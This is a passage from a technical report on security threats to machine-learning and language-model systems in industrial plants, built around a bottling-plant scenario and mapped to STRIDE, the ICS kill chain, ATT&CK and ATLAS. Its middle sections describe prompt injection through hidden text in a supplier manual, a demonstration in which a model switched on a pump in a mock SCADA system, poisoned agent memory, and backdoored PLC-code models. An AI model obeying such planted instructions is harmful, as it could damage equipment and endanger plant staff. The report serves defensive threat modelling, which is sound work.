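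*ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (Kampourakis, Kampourakis and colleagues, 2026) examines 83 datasets described in 18 earlier studies. Only 15.7% contain data from real operations. While 85.5% concentrate on the late stage of an attack, when the attacker disrupts the process, just 8.4% follow an attack from the office network into the plant. The datasets contain almost no evidence from field devices at Purdue level 0. Because the sample includes only datasets that earlier studies had described, these figures may not represent all existing datasets.

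The lack of level 0 data affects the experiments. Kravchik and colleagues had to simulate their attacks because SWaT's records contained the false sensor values but not the true ones, so a researcher can't calculate how far the reported water level was from the real one. Erba and colleagues had a related problem with BATADAL, because somebody had already concealed the attacks in the original data by hand. They recreated the attacks without the concealment so that they could conceal them in their own way.

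Public datasets also rarely record the same event at different levels of a plant. *Recovering Process Variables from Industrial Network Traffic via Search-Based Optimization* (2026) includes scenarios in which the supervisory records look normal while the control-level records contain the attack values. The scenarios combine SWaT attack data with normal operation, so they can test whether comparing the two levels reveals the deception, but they can't show how often a real attacker could produce it.

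The largest gap is in testing over time. None of the 18 studies that Kampourakis and colleagues audited reports a streaming evaluation, in which a model receives data in order as it would in a working plant. Fewer than half separate training and test data carefully. The SWaT dataset covers seven days of normal operation and four days with attacks, which is too short to show how a detector would behave over a year of monthly retraining, seasonal changes and worn parts. A slow poisoning attack might work better under those conditions because staff expect drift, or worse because real changes keep overwriting the false ones.

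### Sensors controlled, physical consistency and duration

A taxonomy for plants could record each of the three limits as a separate dimension. The table applies them to the test cases.

| Case | What the attacker controls | Physical consistency | Duration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inspection | One object in front of one camera | Only the camera checks for cracks, so nothing contradicts it | One photograph per bottle |
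| Maintenance | Stored vibration and temperature records | False records have to fit each other and other data, such as motor current | Until retraining, then until a bearing wears out |
| Detector | The heating of one pasteuriser | Holds automatically, because the readings are true | About an hour |
| Assistant | No sensors | The proposed pressure has to seem plausible to a control-room operator | Until someone accepts the proposal |

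For the first dimension, an analyst should record which sensors the attacker controls and which components receive the false values, as well as the number of sensors. A white-box attacker on WADI needed only four of 82 sensors, while a replay attacker on BATADAL could control most of the sensors and still cause more alarms. Erba and colleagues' attacker deceives only the detector, whereas Kravchik and colleagues' attacker also deceives the PLC and can make it overfill a tank.

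NIST's axes don't distinguish between falsifying a pasteuriser's temperature reading and actually cooling the pasteuriser. An attacker who falsifies the reading has to make it agree with other readings, so defences that look for contradictions between sensors help. Actual cooling also changes the steam flow and outlet temperature, which keeps the readings consistent, so it calls for a fixed limit on the temperature itself.

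A taxonomy needs more than one entry for duration, since preparation, deception and damage can take very different amounts of time. Some defences exclude slow attackers from their threat models. *zkSTAR* (2025), a system for detecting attacks in industrial time series, assumes that adversaries manipulate data at a single point and lack long-term control of the sensing and control hardware. These assumptions are reasonable for a sudden attack on a sensor, but an operator worried about a patient insider would need a detector tested under different ones.

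## Attacks on language-model assistants and agents in plants

An attacker can hide an instruction in a supplier's manual, and a language model that reads it may follow it as readily as instructions from the plant's own staff. Unlike a falsified sensor reading, the hidden instruction doesn't have to be consistent with the plant's true readings. The damage depends mainly on what the operator lets the model do.

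### How language models enter plants

The most modest use of language models in plants is search. *Industrial AI and Its Impact on Automation*, a 2025 ISA position paper, lists searching standards, policies and procedures among the benefits of generative AI. Models also do paperwork, such as turning sensor logs and technicians' notes into work orders, and they write PLC programs. *Watch Out Your Industrial Copilots* (An, Xiaoxia and colleagues, 2026) names Siemens's Industrial Copilots as a commercial example of models that write such programs. Some researchers want to go further and use models as advisers or supervisors in control rooms. The ISA paper counts prompt injection among the "genuinely new forms of attack" on AI systems.

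Many assistants and agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard from Anthropic. Adapters now translate MCP requests into industrial protocols such as Modbus, so a model in an ordinary chat program can read a controller's values and, if the adapter allows, change them.

### Injection, poisoning and excessive agency

In **direct prompt injection**, the attacker gives the model an instruction directly, for example by typing it into the chat window. In **indirect prompt injection**, the attacker puts the instruction in outside content that the model reads later, such as a web page, an email or a tool's response. Both definitions follow *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026). The direct form requires an insider or a stolen account, but it can still be useful to an attacker in a plant. For example, an employee whose account can't change setpoints might use an assistant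 with wider permissions to change them.

Injection and evasion both change a model's input during use. Evasion causes a wrong answer within the model's assigned task, as when the camera model passes a cracked bottle, whereas injection replaces the task or adds to it. Some attacks combine the two, using evasion's optimisation methods to find a string of characters that makes a model follow the attacker's instructions.

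Prompt injection is harder to prevent than SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field meant for data, such as the remarks box of a maintenance form. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately, so the database never runs the data as commands. A language model receives the plant's instructions, the question and the manual as one sequence of text, and *Skill-Inject* (2026) attributes prompt injection to models' inability to tell instructions from data. Filters and training reduce the problem, but they don't rule it out as separating commands from data does for SQL injection.

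An attacker can also poison the documents an assistant searches. Such an assistant typically converts the question and every stored passage into vectors, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and passes the closest matches to the model. If somebody changes the recommended pressure in a manual from 4.0 to 5.5 bar, the model will repeat the error. A filter that looks for suspicious instructions won't catch the change, because only a number is different. Memory poisoning similarly corrupts the notes that some agents keep between sessions, so one bad document can affect an agent weeks after it was read.

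In tool misuse, an agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way. This is possible when the operator has given the model more functions, permissions or autonomy than its job requires, a design fault called **excessive agency**. With this fault, a mistake by the model can cause damage as easily as an attack can.

### The assistant case at each trust boundary

A trust boundary is a point where data or commands pass from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted one. The assistant case involves several. Suppose the bottling plant's carbonator normally runs at 4.0 bar, the safety system shuts off the gas at 6.0 bar, and the white text in the manual tells any assistant to recommend 5.5 bar.

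The manual first passes from the supplier's website into the plant's document store. A virus scanner finds nothing, because the file contains no program. Software that compares the text in the file with the text visible on the page would find the hidden line, but it wouldn't detect a false pressure printed in the visible text.

When someone asks about flat drinks, the assistant retrieves the page and adds the supplier's text to the same input as the plant's own instructions. The model may ignore the hidden line, flag it as suspicious or follow it. Only the model's learned behaviour separates the supplier's text from the plant's instructions, so engineers can measure how often that separation holds but can't set the rate to a fixed value.

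If the model follows the injected line, it proposes a tool call to set the carbonator to 5.5 bar. An injection can influence which tool the model selects, what values it supplies and how it interprets later results. The output could therefore also include a convincing reason for the proposal, perhaps that low pressure is making the drinks flat.

The last boundary is between the proposal and the PLC, where the plant currently relies on a control-room operator. An operator who checks the manual will find no mention of 5.5 bar and may become suspicious, but one who reads only the assistant's explanation has little reason to object. A PLC limit of 4.5 bar would stop the change, but the attacker could then ask for 4.4 bar, so engineers have to set the limit low enough that every value below it is tolerable.

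### Read-only, recommending and acting systems

The same hidden line has different consequences depending on the assistant's authority.

| System | What the hidden line can cause | Remaining barriers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read-only | A false answer, or a leak of plant data if the model can also contact outside systems | Someone has to believe the answer and enter the setpoint by hand |
| Recommending | A dangerous proposal that needs only approval | The control-room operator, then any PLC limit |
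| Acting | A changed setpoint | An automatic permission check, if there is one, and any PLC limit |

For a recommending system, the chance that one question leads to a harmful change is

P(change) = P(model follows the text) × P(person accepts) × P(checks allow it).

If the model follows the hidden line in the manual 57% of the time, the person accepts one bad proposal in ten and there is no PLC limit, each question has a 5.7% chance of leading to a harmful change. Because the line stays in the manual, the chance of at least one harmful change after 12 independent questions is 1 − 0.943¹² ≈ 51%. Independence is a pessimistic assumption, since a person who has rejected one odd proposal will probably look harder at the next.

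The second factor can also rise to 1 without anyone redesigning the system. *From Prompt to Plant Shutdown* (veganmosfet, 2025) demonstrated this by connecting Claude Sonnet 4 to a mock-up of a Siemens SCADA system through an open-source MCP server. The blogger hid white text in a PDF attached to an email and asked the model for a summary. The model wrote the summary and also switched on a pump in the mock-up. The user had already clicked "always accept" for this kind of request, so no further confirmation prompt appeared.

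That click changed the system from one that recommends actions to one that takes them. The demonstration very closely resembles the assistant case, but it is a single success with no count of failures, and the damaged machines in the post are fictional. In a follow-up, veganmosfet (2025) replaced the PDF with a web page and the chat program with a simple purpose-built agent, and the pump switched on again.

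For plants, veganmosfet recommends read-only access by default and confirmation of every action. Read-only access is the stronger measure, because people tire of confirming. If 999 of every 1,000 proposals a control-room operator sees are sound, approving them without reading is almost always right and becomes a habit that is hard to resist.

### The OWASP lists

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit foundation whose "top ten" lists are common checklists for software developers. Two of these lists cover language models. OWASP (2026) published the current list for language-model applications on 3 August, and SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives its categories in order. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduced the list for agents in December 2025.

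| No. | Language-model applications | Agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Prompt injection | Agent goal hijack |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Tool misuse |
| 3 | Excessive agency | Identity and privilege abuse |
| 4 | Supply chain risks | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | Unexpected code execution |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Memory and context poisoning |
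| 7 | Misinformation | Insecure inter-agent communication |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | Cascading failures |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Human-agent trust exploitation |
| 10 | Improper output handling | Rogue agents |

Prompt injection ranks first in OWASP's top ten because of practitioners' judgement. On recorded incidents alone, it would not make the list, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP says teams work hard to prevent injection, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. That may be right, but there would also be few recorded incidents if the attack were rare, or if databases filed successful injections under the leaks they caused. OWASP's definition also includes input from legitimate users that unintentionally changes a model's behaviour, so even a complete count would include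 accidents as well as attacks.

Excessive agency, which rose from sixth place to third, has better support. In a September release, OWASP (2026) quotes Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, who calls it the risk on which expert judgement and the incident record agree most clearly. Operators can also do more about it than about any other entry, because they can remove a write permission without waiting for a solution to prompt injection.

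The first list directly matches the assistant case. It names the mechanism and advises developers to assume that the model will eventually follow a hostile instruction, and to restrict what the model can do and what its output can reach. Judging by its categories, the list doesn't cover the inspection and detector cases. Its "Data and model poisoning" category describes the mechanism of the maintenance case, but the compressor model is outside the list's scope because it isn't a language model.

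The agent list also covers the assistant case directly, but under several entries. The hidden line hijacks the agent's goal, the setpoint change misuses a tool, and a persuasive explanation exploits the control-room operator's trust. Two analysts could reasonably file the same incident under different entries. Sotiropoulos and colleagues illustrate most entries with incidents, all from office and developer software, such as Amazon's coding assistant Q and the memory of Google's Gemini.

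OWASP has also taken over the Agent Control Standard, which deals with enforcing limits on an agent while it is running. This may be more useful for plants than either list, because it addresses the boundary between proposing an action and executing it.

### The OpenClaw investigation

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that can complete tasks across a user's systems without continuous human oversight. In February 2026, MITRE (2026) examined four cases involving OpenClaw and mapped them to its ATLAS knowledge base, whose matrix includes techniques for attacking agents.

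In the first case, a researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control interfaces open to the internet, took stored passwords from the agent's configuration and gained full control of the software container it ran in. Other researchers showed that a "skill", an add-on that users share, could contain a malicious prompt that made the agent run an attacker's code. Their example was downloaded more than 4,000 times within an hour, partly because weaknesses in the sharing site made it look trustworthy. A third attack needed only a click on a link to change the agent's configuration, which could switch off user confirmation and let commands run outside the protected environment.

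The fourth case is the most similar to the assistant case. Researchers at the security company HiddenLayer put hidden instructions in a web page, and the agent ran a script that added lasting instructions to its future prompts. The attacker could then send new commands from a server. MITRE found that OpenClaw stored web content, user commands and the output of add-ons in the same memory, with no trust levels or expiry date. If the bottling plant's assistant had such a memory, staff would have to clear it as well as replace the altered manual to end the attack.

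In its report, MITRE identified seven new attack techniques. It recommended countermeasures such as having a human approve actions, restricting tool use after the agent has read untrusted data, and separating the component that reads outside text from the one that acts. The report therefore applies directly to language-model assistants, although none of its four cases involves a plant.

Researchers produced all four cases, so the cases show that such attacks are possible but are little evidence of how often criminals carry them out. MITRE treats a technique's maturity as a proxy for its real-world likelihood, so a technique that researchers often demonstrate would score high even if attackers rarely used it.

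### Experiments with industrial tasks

In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026) tested prompt injection on five models performing six industrial paperwork tasks, including writing maintenance work orders and inspection reports. They used invented but realistic documents and placed the attacker's text either in the source document or at the end of the prompt. The text contained instructions to override the model's original instructions, omit or falsify information, break the required format or leak data. A program searched each output for signs that the attack had worked.

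The attacks succeeded in 65.1% of 3,000 trials, and in 57.0% of those with the text inside a document. The design as described, with three wordings of each attack, would give 4,500 trials, so its exact form is unclear. The average is a poor guide to the risk at any particular plant because success rates varied widely between models. Three small open models had rates between 83.8% and 89.7%, GPT-4o had 55.8%, and a version of Claude Sonnet had 10.7%. Some plants may prefer to run a small model on their own server so that their data stays on site, but they would face a very different risk from plants using one of the two commercial models.

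Falsification worked best, with 97% success on maintenance work orders. Even Claude Sonnet, which almost never followed an overt instruction to override its task, accepted false information in 45% of trials. Watson and colleagues suggest that this is because a correction looks like ordinary work. Real maintenance notes are full of corrections, such as a remark that an earlier reading came from a faulty sensor, so a model that rejected them all would be useless. The researchers recommend comparing the output with several sources.

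An and colleagues poisoned models that write PLC code by training them on pairs of prompts and malicious programs, so that a natural-sounding trigger in an engineer's request produced harmful control logic. The attack succeeded in 82.92% of attempts on average. The malicious programs were more than 95% similar in meaning to harmless ones and passed quality checks. The attacker has to supply or alter the model itself, which hiding a line in a manual doesn't require. Input filters don't help much, because the engineer's request is itself harmless.

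In *NRT-Bench*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) put language models in charge of a simulated nuclear control room. Five agents with different roles, all running on the same model, operated the plant while an attacker sent messages posing as someone such as a regulator, a manager or a vendor. The attacker had up to ten turns and learned something about the effect of each message. A session counted as a successful attack only if the simulator lost a critical safety function, so no other language model had to judge the harm.

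Lee and colleagues replayed the same 149 recorded attacks against four models. Between 13 (8.7%) and 18 (12.1%) succeeded against each model, a difference too small to rank the models. The models mostly failed on different attacks. Fifty attacks succeeded against at least one model and none succeeded against all four, so a panel of the four models in which any member could veto an action would in theory have blocked every attack. But such a panel might also veto actions the plant needs, and an attacker who knew about it could write messages aimed at all its members.

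A separate experiment with freshly generated attacks gave higher rates, 23.7% for GPT-5.4-mini and 37.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Haiku had the lowest rate of the four models in the replay but the higher of the two here, so neither figure alone is a good basis for a plant to choose a model.

This experiment also tested ten protective layers, such as a two-person rule and a check on the sender's identity. They reduced successful attacks on GPT-5.4-mini from 27.1% to 20.2%, while the rate for Claude Haiku rose from 36.4% to 38.5%. Lee and colleagues conclude that a defence can help one model and hurt another. The results are good evidence that a defence can fail to help, but with about 288 sessions on each side, the two-point rise could easily be chance. One likely reason the layers didn't help Claude Haiku is that they check structured requests, and it more often expressed harmful decisions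 in ordinary prose.

A set of rules replaced the person who approves important actions, so the results don't show how a tired control-room operator would behave. The simulated plant also consists only of text. Persuading a team of agents over ten messages is a different attack from hiding one line in a manual.

### Results from office software

Much of the evidence on prompt injection comes from systems that control no physical equipment. *RIPA* (2026), a study of attacks on robots through their sensors, points out that AgentDojo, a well-known test of indirect injection, covers only software agents without actuators. Studies of robots are closer to plant conditions but can be small. RoboPAIR reported a 100% success rate in its attacks on robots, with a sample size of five.

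*NetInjectBench* (2026) concerns agents that manage computer networks, whose actions have operational consequences. Undefended agents took an unsafe action in 82.5% of 240 runs. A safety instruction in the prompt reduced this to 25.6%, and a second model that removed suspicious content reduced it to 10%. The second model also raised the share of useful actions from 16.7% to 84.6%.

Ten per cent is still far too high for an agent that can change a carbonator's pressure. *NetInjectBench* also tests a gate outside the model that relies on trusted records instead of the text the model has read. In the bottling plant, the gate could require an approved change order from a system that the assistant can't write to and its documents can't alter. This approach should apply to plants better than the percentages do, because it doesn't depend on how a particular model responds to particular wording.

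A successful attack may also mean something different in a plant. In office software, sending a confidential file is already the harm. In a plant, an agent's command may have no lasting effect, because an interlock blocks it or the next recipe change overwrites it. Counts of accepted tool calls can therefore overstate the danger to a plant with good interlocks. They can also understate it, because physical damage such as a burst bottle can't be undone from a backup, as the deletion of an office file can. *PLCBench* (2026) examines whether language-model agents can turn access to a PLC into sustained physical impact, though there the agent is the attacker's tool and not the target.

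When a plant uses one agent to check another, the same prompt injection can reach both. Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026), in *When Prompts Control Robots*, found that an injection can spread between robot agents through shared parts of their prompts. If the bottling plant added a second agent to review setpoint proposals and gave it the same manual, both agents would read the hidden line. A reviewer given only the proposed pressure and the PLC's permitted range would not see the attacker's text, and a few lines of ordinary code could make that comparison instead.

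## STRIDE, the ICS kill chain, ATT&amp;CK and ATLAS

The hidden line in the supplier's manual reaches the carbonator through a website, a document store, a language model and a control-room operator. Security engineers use threat models to trace routes like this. STRIDE sorts threats by the security property they violate, and the ICS kill chain puts an intruder's steps in order. The US non-profit MITRE publishes two knowledge bases of what attackers do at each step, ATT&CK for attacks on computers and control systems and ATLAS for attacks on AI.

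### STRIDE's six threats

Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised STRIDE at Microsoft in 1999 to help programmers find weaknesses in their software. Each letter stands for a type of threat.

| Threat | Property it violates | Example in the bottling plant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spoofing | Authentication | A laptop poses as the SCADA server and sends commands to the filler's PLC |
| Tampering | Integrity | A contractor writes false compressor records into the historian |
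| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | The contractor denies it, and no log shows who wrote the records |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | A competitor copies the inspection photographs |
| Denial of service | Availability | A flood of traffic cuts SCADA off from the pasteuriser |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | An employee changes a setpoint that only a supervisor may change |

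An analyst starts with a data-flow diagram, which shows the programs that process data, the places that store it, the outside people and systems that supply or receive it, and the flows between them. The analyst then considers which threats apply to each element. A program can face all six STRIDE threats, while a data flow can face only tampering, information disclosure and denial of service. Each threat suggests a type of countermeasure, such as digital signatures against tampering.

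### Is a misleading image "tampering"?

Tampering means changing data or code without authorisation. In the inspection case, the camera takes an accurate photograph of a cracked bottle with a sticker on it. Nobody has changed the file, and a digital signature on it would verify correctly, so on this reading there has been no tampering.

An analyst could extend the diagram to include the bottle. The light travelling from the bottle to the camera then counts as a data flow, and the glass supplier has tampered with it. This is a legitimate use of STRIDE, but it doesn't lead to a useful defence because light can't be digitally signed.

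The other STRIDE categories fit no better. The cracked bottle passes for a sound one, which resembles spoofing, but spoofing normally concerns the identity of a user or machine. The bottle also gets past a checkpoint that should have stopped it, which resembles elevation of privilege. Microsoft's 2019 guidance on threat modelling for machine learning similarly compared targeted misclassification to remote elevation of privilege. If the label is meant to help an engineer find a defence, evasion isn't tampering, even though the supplier has physically altered the bottle.

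Poisoning fits STRIDE more easily, because the historian is a data store and false records in it are tampering. If the contractor's account has permission to write there, access controls won't stop the contractor, but an analyst considering "repudiation" would at least ask for a log of who wrote what. However, none of the six threats would lead the analyst to consider what a model will learn from the records at the next retraining.

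In the detector case, lowering the pasteuriser's temperature through its PLC is tampering, but STRIDE has no category for lowering it slowly enough that the detection model misses the change. The assistant case begins with tampering on the supplier's website, which many analysts would leave off a diagram of the plant. It then becomes a kind of elevation of privilege, because an outsider can put a proposal in front of the control-room operator. STRIDE is therefore a partial match for the maintenance, detector and assistant cases and, on the strict reading of tampering, no match for the inspection case. A skilled analyst might still find all four attacks with STRIDE, because it is a set of prompts and its results depend heavily on who uses it.

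### STRIDE-AI

In 2021, Lara Mauri and Ernesto Damiani published STRIDE-AI, which adapts STRIDE to machine learning. They start from the assets at each stage of a model's life, such as raw data, training sets and the trained model. They then use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to work out how each asset could fail and what would follow, and link each failure to a STRIDE threat.

FMEA adds the step that plain STRIDE lacks in the maintenance case. The asset is the training set, the failure is that records meant to represent a healthy machine show signs of a worn bearing, and the effect is that the model gives no warning. FMEA is also practical because many plant engineers already use it for machines.

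They often rank failures by multiplying scores from 1 to 10 for severity (S), occurrence (O) and difficulty of detection (D):

priority = S × O × D.

A missed bearing failure might score 9 × 2 × 5 = 90, with an occurrence of 2 because the model has rarely missed one. But an attacker causes the failure on purpose, so its past frequency is a poor guide. With an occurrence of 8, the priority would be 360. An operator who extends an existing FMEA to attacks should rescore occurrence by how easily somebody could cause the failure.

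STRIDE-AI also redefines the security properties for models. For instance, a model counts as available only if its outputs are useful, so poisoning that ruins a model would be denial of service even if the computer keeps running. This definition helps less with the inspection case, because the model's outputs are still useful for every bottle without a sticker.

### The two stages of the ICS kill chain

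Unlike STRIDE, the ICS kill chain puts an attacker's steps in order. Michael Assante and Robert M. Lee published it through SANS in 2015. They adapted it from Lockheed Martin's Cyber Kill Chain, a model of intrusions into ordinary computer networks.

Stage 1 of the ICS kill chain is the intrusion. The attacker plans, prepares tools, breaks in, sets up remote control, and then stays in the network to explore it and collect information. In stage 2, the attacker develops an attack for the particular plant, tests it, and carries it out. The second stage is needed because access to a PLC isn't enough for a precise attack. For example, an attacker who wants a carbonator to burst bottles without triggering the gas shut-off has to know how the pressure responds to each command.

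The Monterrey intrusion remained in stage 1, since Dragos found no evidence that the attacker had breached the water utility's OT. The attackers described in the Siemens advisory were exploring controllers and testing tools for later use, which seems closer to stage 2.

The kill chain is useful to defenders because each step is a chance to notice the attacker. Planning, preparing tools, and developing and testing the attack may all happen on the attacker's own equipment, leaving four of the eight steps visible to the operator. If the operator has an independent 20% chance of noticing the attacker at each of these four, the attacker has a 0.8⁴ ≈ 41% chance of going unnoticed.

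The glass supplier skips stage 1. They can develop and test the stickers on their own premises, so the only visible step is the delivery of the bottles. With the same 20% chance of detection, the attack goes unnoticed 80% of the time. The last three steps of the chain still describe evasion through a physical object, but the defender loses most of the chain's benefit.

Poisoning changes the order of events. The contractor in the maintenance case already has an account, so has little need to break in. The final step is spread over months, and the plant's own engineers carry out part of it when they retrain the model. Defenders usually break a kill chain by removing the attacker's access, but here that would not stop the attack unless they also removed the poisoned records and any model trained on them.

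In the detector case, an attacker from outside follows the whole kill chain. They have to reach the PLC and learn how the pasteuriser behaves, and they can use evasion at the end to hide the attack. The kill chain partly fits this case because it covers how the attacker gets in.

### ATT&CK for Enterprise and for ICS

MITRE's ATT&CK is much more detailed than the kill chain. It has separate matrices for enterprise IT, mobile devices and ICS. Each column of a matrix represents a tactic, which is an attacker's aim at a particular stage, and lists techniques for achieving it. Some techniques have more specific sub-techniques.

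A technique's entry has a number, a description, examples of its use, countermeasures and advice on detection. For example, the ICS technique Modify Parameter (T0836) covers changes to the values that determine how a control device acts, such as how many seconds to run a motor. An attacker who lowers the pasteuriser's setpoint would be using this technique.

Alexander, Belisle and Steele (2020) explained the design of the ICS matrix when MITRE launched it. Ten of its 12 tactics also appear in enterprise security under the same or similar names. The other two are specific to industrial control. "Inhibit Response Function" covers attempts to stop alarms, safety systems and people from responding to a dangerous condition, and "Impair Process Control" covers interference with the control of the process.

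ATT&CK mainly draws on public reports of real intrusions. For ICS, these include Stuxnet; Industroyer, which cut power in Ukraine in 2016; and Triton, which targeted a safety system at a petrochemical plant. There is much less evidence for ICS than for office networks. According to the October edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the current version of the ICS matrix draws on 10 campaigns and 14 groups of attackers, compared with 57 campaigns and 178 groups for the Enterprise matrix.

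This standard of evidence excludes speculation but also attacks mistaken for accidents, so the lack of an ICS entry for fooling a model that processes camera images is weak evidence that nobody has done it.

### Versions 19 and 20

MITRE released version 19 on 28 April 2026 and version 20 on 13 October. The table gives MITRE's own counts.

| Matrix and version | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques |
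| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enterprise, v19 | 15 | 222 | 475 |
| Enterprise, v20 | 15 | 227 | 479 |
| ICS, v19 | 12 | 79 | 18 |
| ICS, v20 | 12 | 78 | 26 |

Counts in other sources can differ because of the counting method. Version 19 of MITRE's ICS matrix has 79 distinct techniques, but adding up the techniques under each tactic gives 94 because some serve more than one tactic.

The April edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026) reports that the ICS matrix gained its first sub-techniques and that nine existing entries moved under new parents. "Spoof Reporting Message", for instance, became a sub-technique of Unauthorized Message (T1692). If a plant linked its alarms to the old entry, those links now point to a revoked entry, although the attack itself hasn't changed.

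*MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026), a summary by the security company Positive Technologies, lists five restructured parent techniques in the ICS matrix. MITRE's own list has eight parent techniques with sub-techniques, including Unauthorized Message, so it is the better source for updating links to these techniques.

The second change was in the Enterprise matrix, where MITRE split the tactic Defense Evasion in two. Positive Technologies explains that "Stealth" covers attackers who blend in while the security tools keep running, and "Defense Impairment" covers those who disable or alter the tools. This is close to the difference between evading and poisoning an anomaly detector. Evasion is stealth, because the detector runs normally and misses the slow cooling, while poisoning the detector's training data alters the tool. But the ICS matrix still has a single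 Evasion tactic.

Version 19 also added an Enterprise technique for querying public AI services to research a target or plan an attack (T1682). The Monterrey attacker's use of commercial models fits this technique. According to Positive Technologies, MITRE records behaviour instead of particular tools because AI makes attacks faster and cheaper but doesn't change the underlying actions. This supports the earlier conclusion that existing industrial frameworks largely cover attacks using AI.

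In version 20 of ATT&CK, MITRE added campaigns for attacks on US water utilities and for the AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. It also added more AI-focused and AI-enabled techniques to the Enterprise matrix. The new ICS techniques concern execution and command and control. The number of ICS analytics, which describe how to detect techniques in a plant's data, rose from 96 to 302. The larger set may help users distinguish techniques that can leave similar traces, which is a common difficulty in using the matrix.

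If the pasteuriser slowly cools, for example, the attacker may have changed a parameter (T0836), altered the PLC's program (T0889) or sent an unauthorised command (T1692.001). The steam valve may also be failing. Investigators can't identify the cause from the temperature record alone, so they would also need network records and a trusted copy of the PLC's program to compare with the running version.

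### ATLAS and its maturity labels

ATLAS applies the same structure to attacks on AI. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) justify a separate knowledge base by arguing that traditional cybersecurity models don't fully capture the attack paths that AI introduces.

The July 2026 data file from MITRE (2026) has 16 tactics. Fourteen of them link to tactics in ATT&CK's Enterprise matrix, and none links to the ICS matrix. The two without a link are AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, which covers preparations such as training a substitute model or poisoning the target.

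One of the links is also now slightly misleading. ATLAS still links its Defense Evasion tactic to TA0005 in ATT&CK, but version 19 of ATT&CK split that tactic in two and kept the number for Stealth. An analyst who follows the link for an attack that disables a detector will arrive at the wrong half.

Published counts of ATLAS techniques vary widely. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) gives 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies for September 2025. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a vendor's guide, gives 84 techniques for November 2025. AICSR, a reference site, counts 101 in the data file for May 2026, while EC-Council, a security training body, gives 170 techniques and 57 case studies. The last two figures may be compatible if EC-Council included 69 sub-techniques that AICSR left out. ATLAS now has monthly releases, so a count is of little use without a version number.

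An ATLAS technique has most of the same parts as one in ATT&CK, plus a label for the maturity of the evidence:

- **Feasible** means that the technique has worked in research.
- **Demonstrated** means that it has worked in a red-team exercise, in which security staff play the attacker, or in a demonstration on a realistic system.
- **Realized** means that an attacker has used it in a real incident.

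According to MITRE's fact sheet, ATLAS is based on real attacks and realistic demonstrations. The "feasible" label shows that it also includes laboratory results. ATLAS therefore accepts attacks that nobody has yet seen in practice more readily than ATT&CK does, and users can filter these out by label.

ATLAS's maturity labels are easy to misread in a plant. Its main entry for evasion, MITRE's *Evade AI Model* (AML.T0015), includes fooling malware detectors and using deepfakes to defeat biometric checks. PromptRiskDB, a third-party copy of ATLAS data, lists the technique's maturity as "realized". That means someone has fooled some model in a real incident, not necessarily an inspection camera. The experiments on water testbeds and hydraulic rigs would justify only "feasible" for the plant versions of these attacks. The attack in which a hidden instruction switched on a pump in a mock SCADA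 system is harder to label, because analysts could reasonably disagree about whether the system was realistic.

An operator may be more interested in ATLAS's case studies, but their total number doesn't show how many, if any, concern plants. MITRE labels techniques by platform, such as "Predictive AI", "Agentic AI" and "Enterprise", but these labels don't distinguish industrial plants from other settings. The four OpenClaw cases, for instance, all involved an agent on ordinary computers.

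ATLAS's priorities may also reflect the 16 organisations that Cunningham and Dotter thank for their work on it. Five are banks, and most of the others sell software, security or consulting. Siemens is the only major maker of industrial controllers, and none is an electricity or water company. The project's first scenarios for simulating attacks on AI were prompt injections against organisations' chatbots. ATLAS could still cover plants well, but banks have little reason to contribute cases from them.

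### The test cases as technique chains

The table follows each attack from entry to physical effect. Numbers beginning with T are ICS techniques in version 19 of MITRE's list. Version 20 deprecates some ICS entries, so anyone copying the numbers into an audit should check them against the current list.

| Case | Way in | Manipulation of the model (ATLAS) | From model to process | Effect in the plant (ICS) |
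| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inspection | AI Model Access, through the physical environment (ATLAS) | Craft Adversarial Data; Evade AI Model | PLC acts on a wrong verdict. Nearest entry: Manipulation of View (T0832) | Damage to Property (T0879) |
| Maintenance | Valid Accounts (T0859) | Poison Training Data | Engineers rely on a missing warning. Nearest entry: Manipulation of View (T0832) | Loss of Availability (T0826) |
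| Detector | Default Credentials (T1694.001), then Modify Parameter (T0836) | Evade AI Model | Staff receive no alarm. Nearest entry: Alarm Suppression (T0878) | Manipulation of Control (T0831); Loss of Productivity and Revenue (T0828) |
| Assistant | Supply Chain Compromise (T0862) | LLM Prompt Injection | Control-room operator accepts a proposal. Nearest entry: User Execution (T0863) | Manipulation of Control (T0831) |

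Several of these matches are loose. MITRE describes Valid Accounts in terms of stolen or default credentials, so the entry suits an intruder better than a contractor who uses their own login. Supply Chain Compromise concerns products, such as devices or software, that somebody has manipulated before delivery. Whether a manual counts is debatable. A bottle with a sticker is a manipulated product, but it doesn't give the glass supplier access to the control system, which is the technique's purpose.

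ATLAS describes the glass supplier's way in better, because its tactic for model access explicitly includes access to the physical environment where a model's data is collected. PromptRiskDB's copy of ATLAS describes an adversarial image as one that the model misclassifies but a person would still recognise correctly. The bottle with the sticker fits this description if a worker could see the crack beside the sticker. If the coating hides the crack from people as well, the bottle doesn't fit, and a more robust model wouldn't help.

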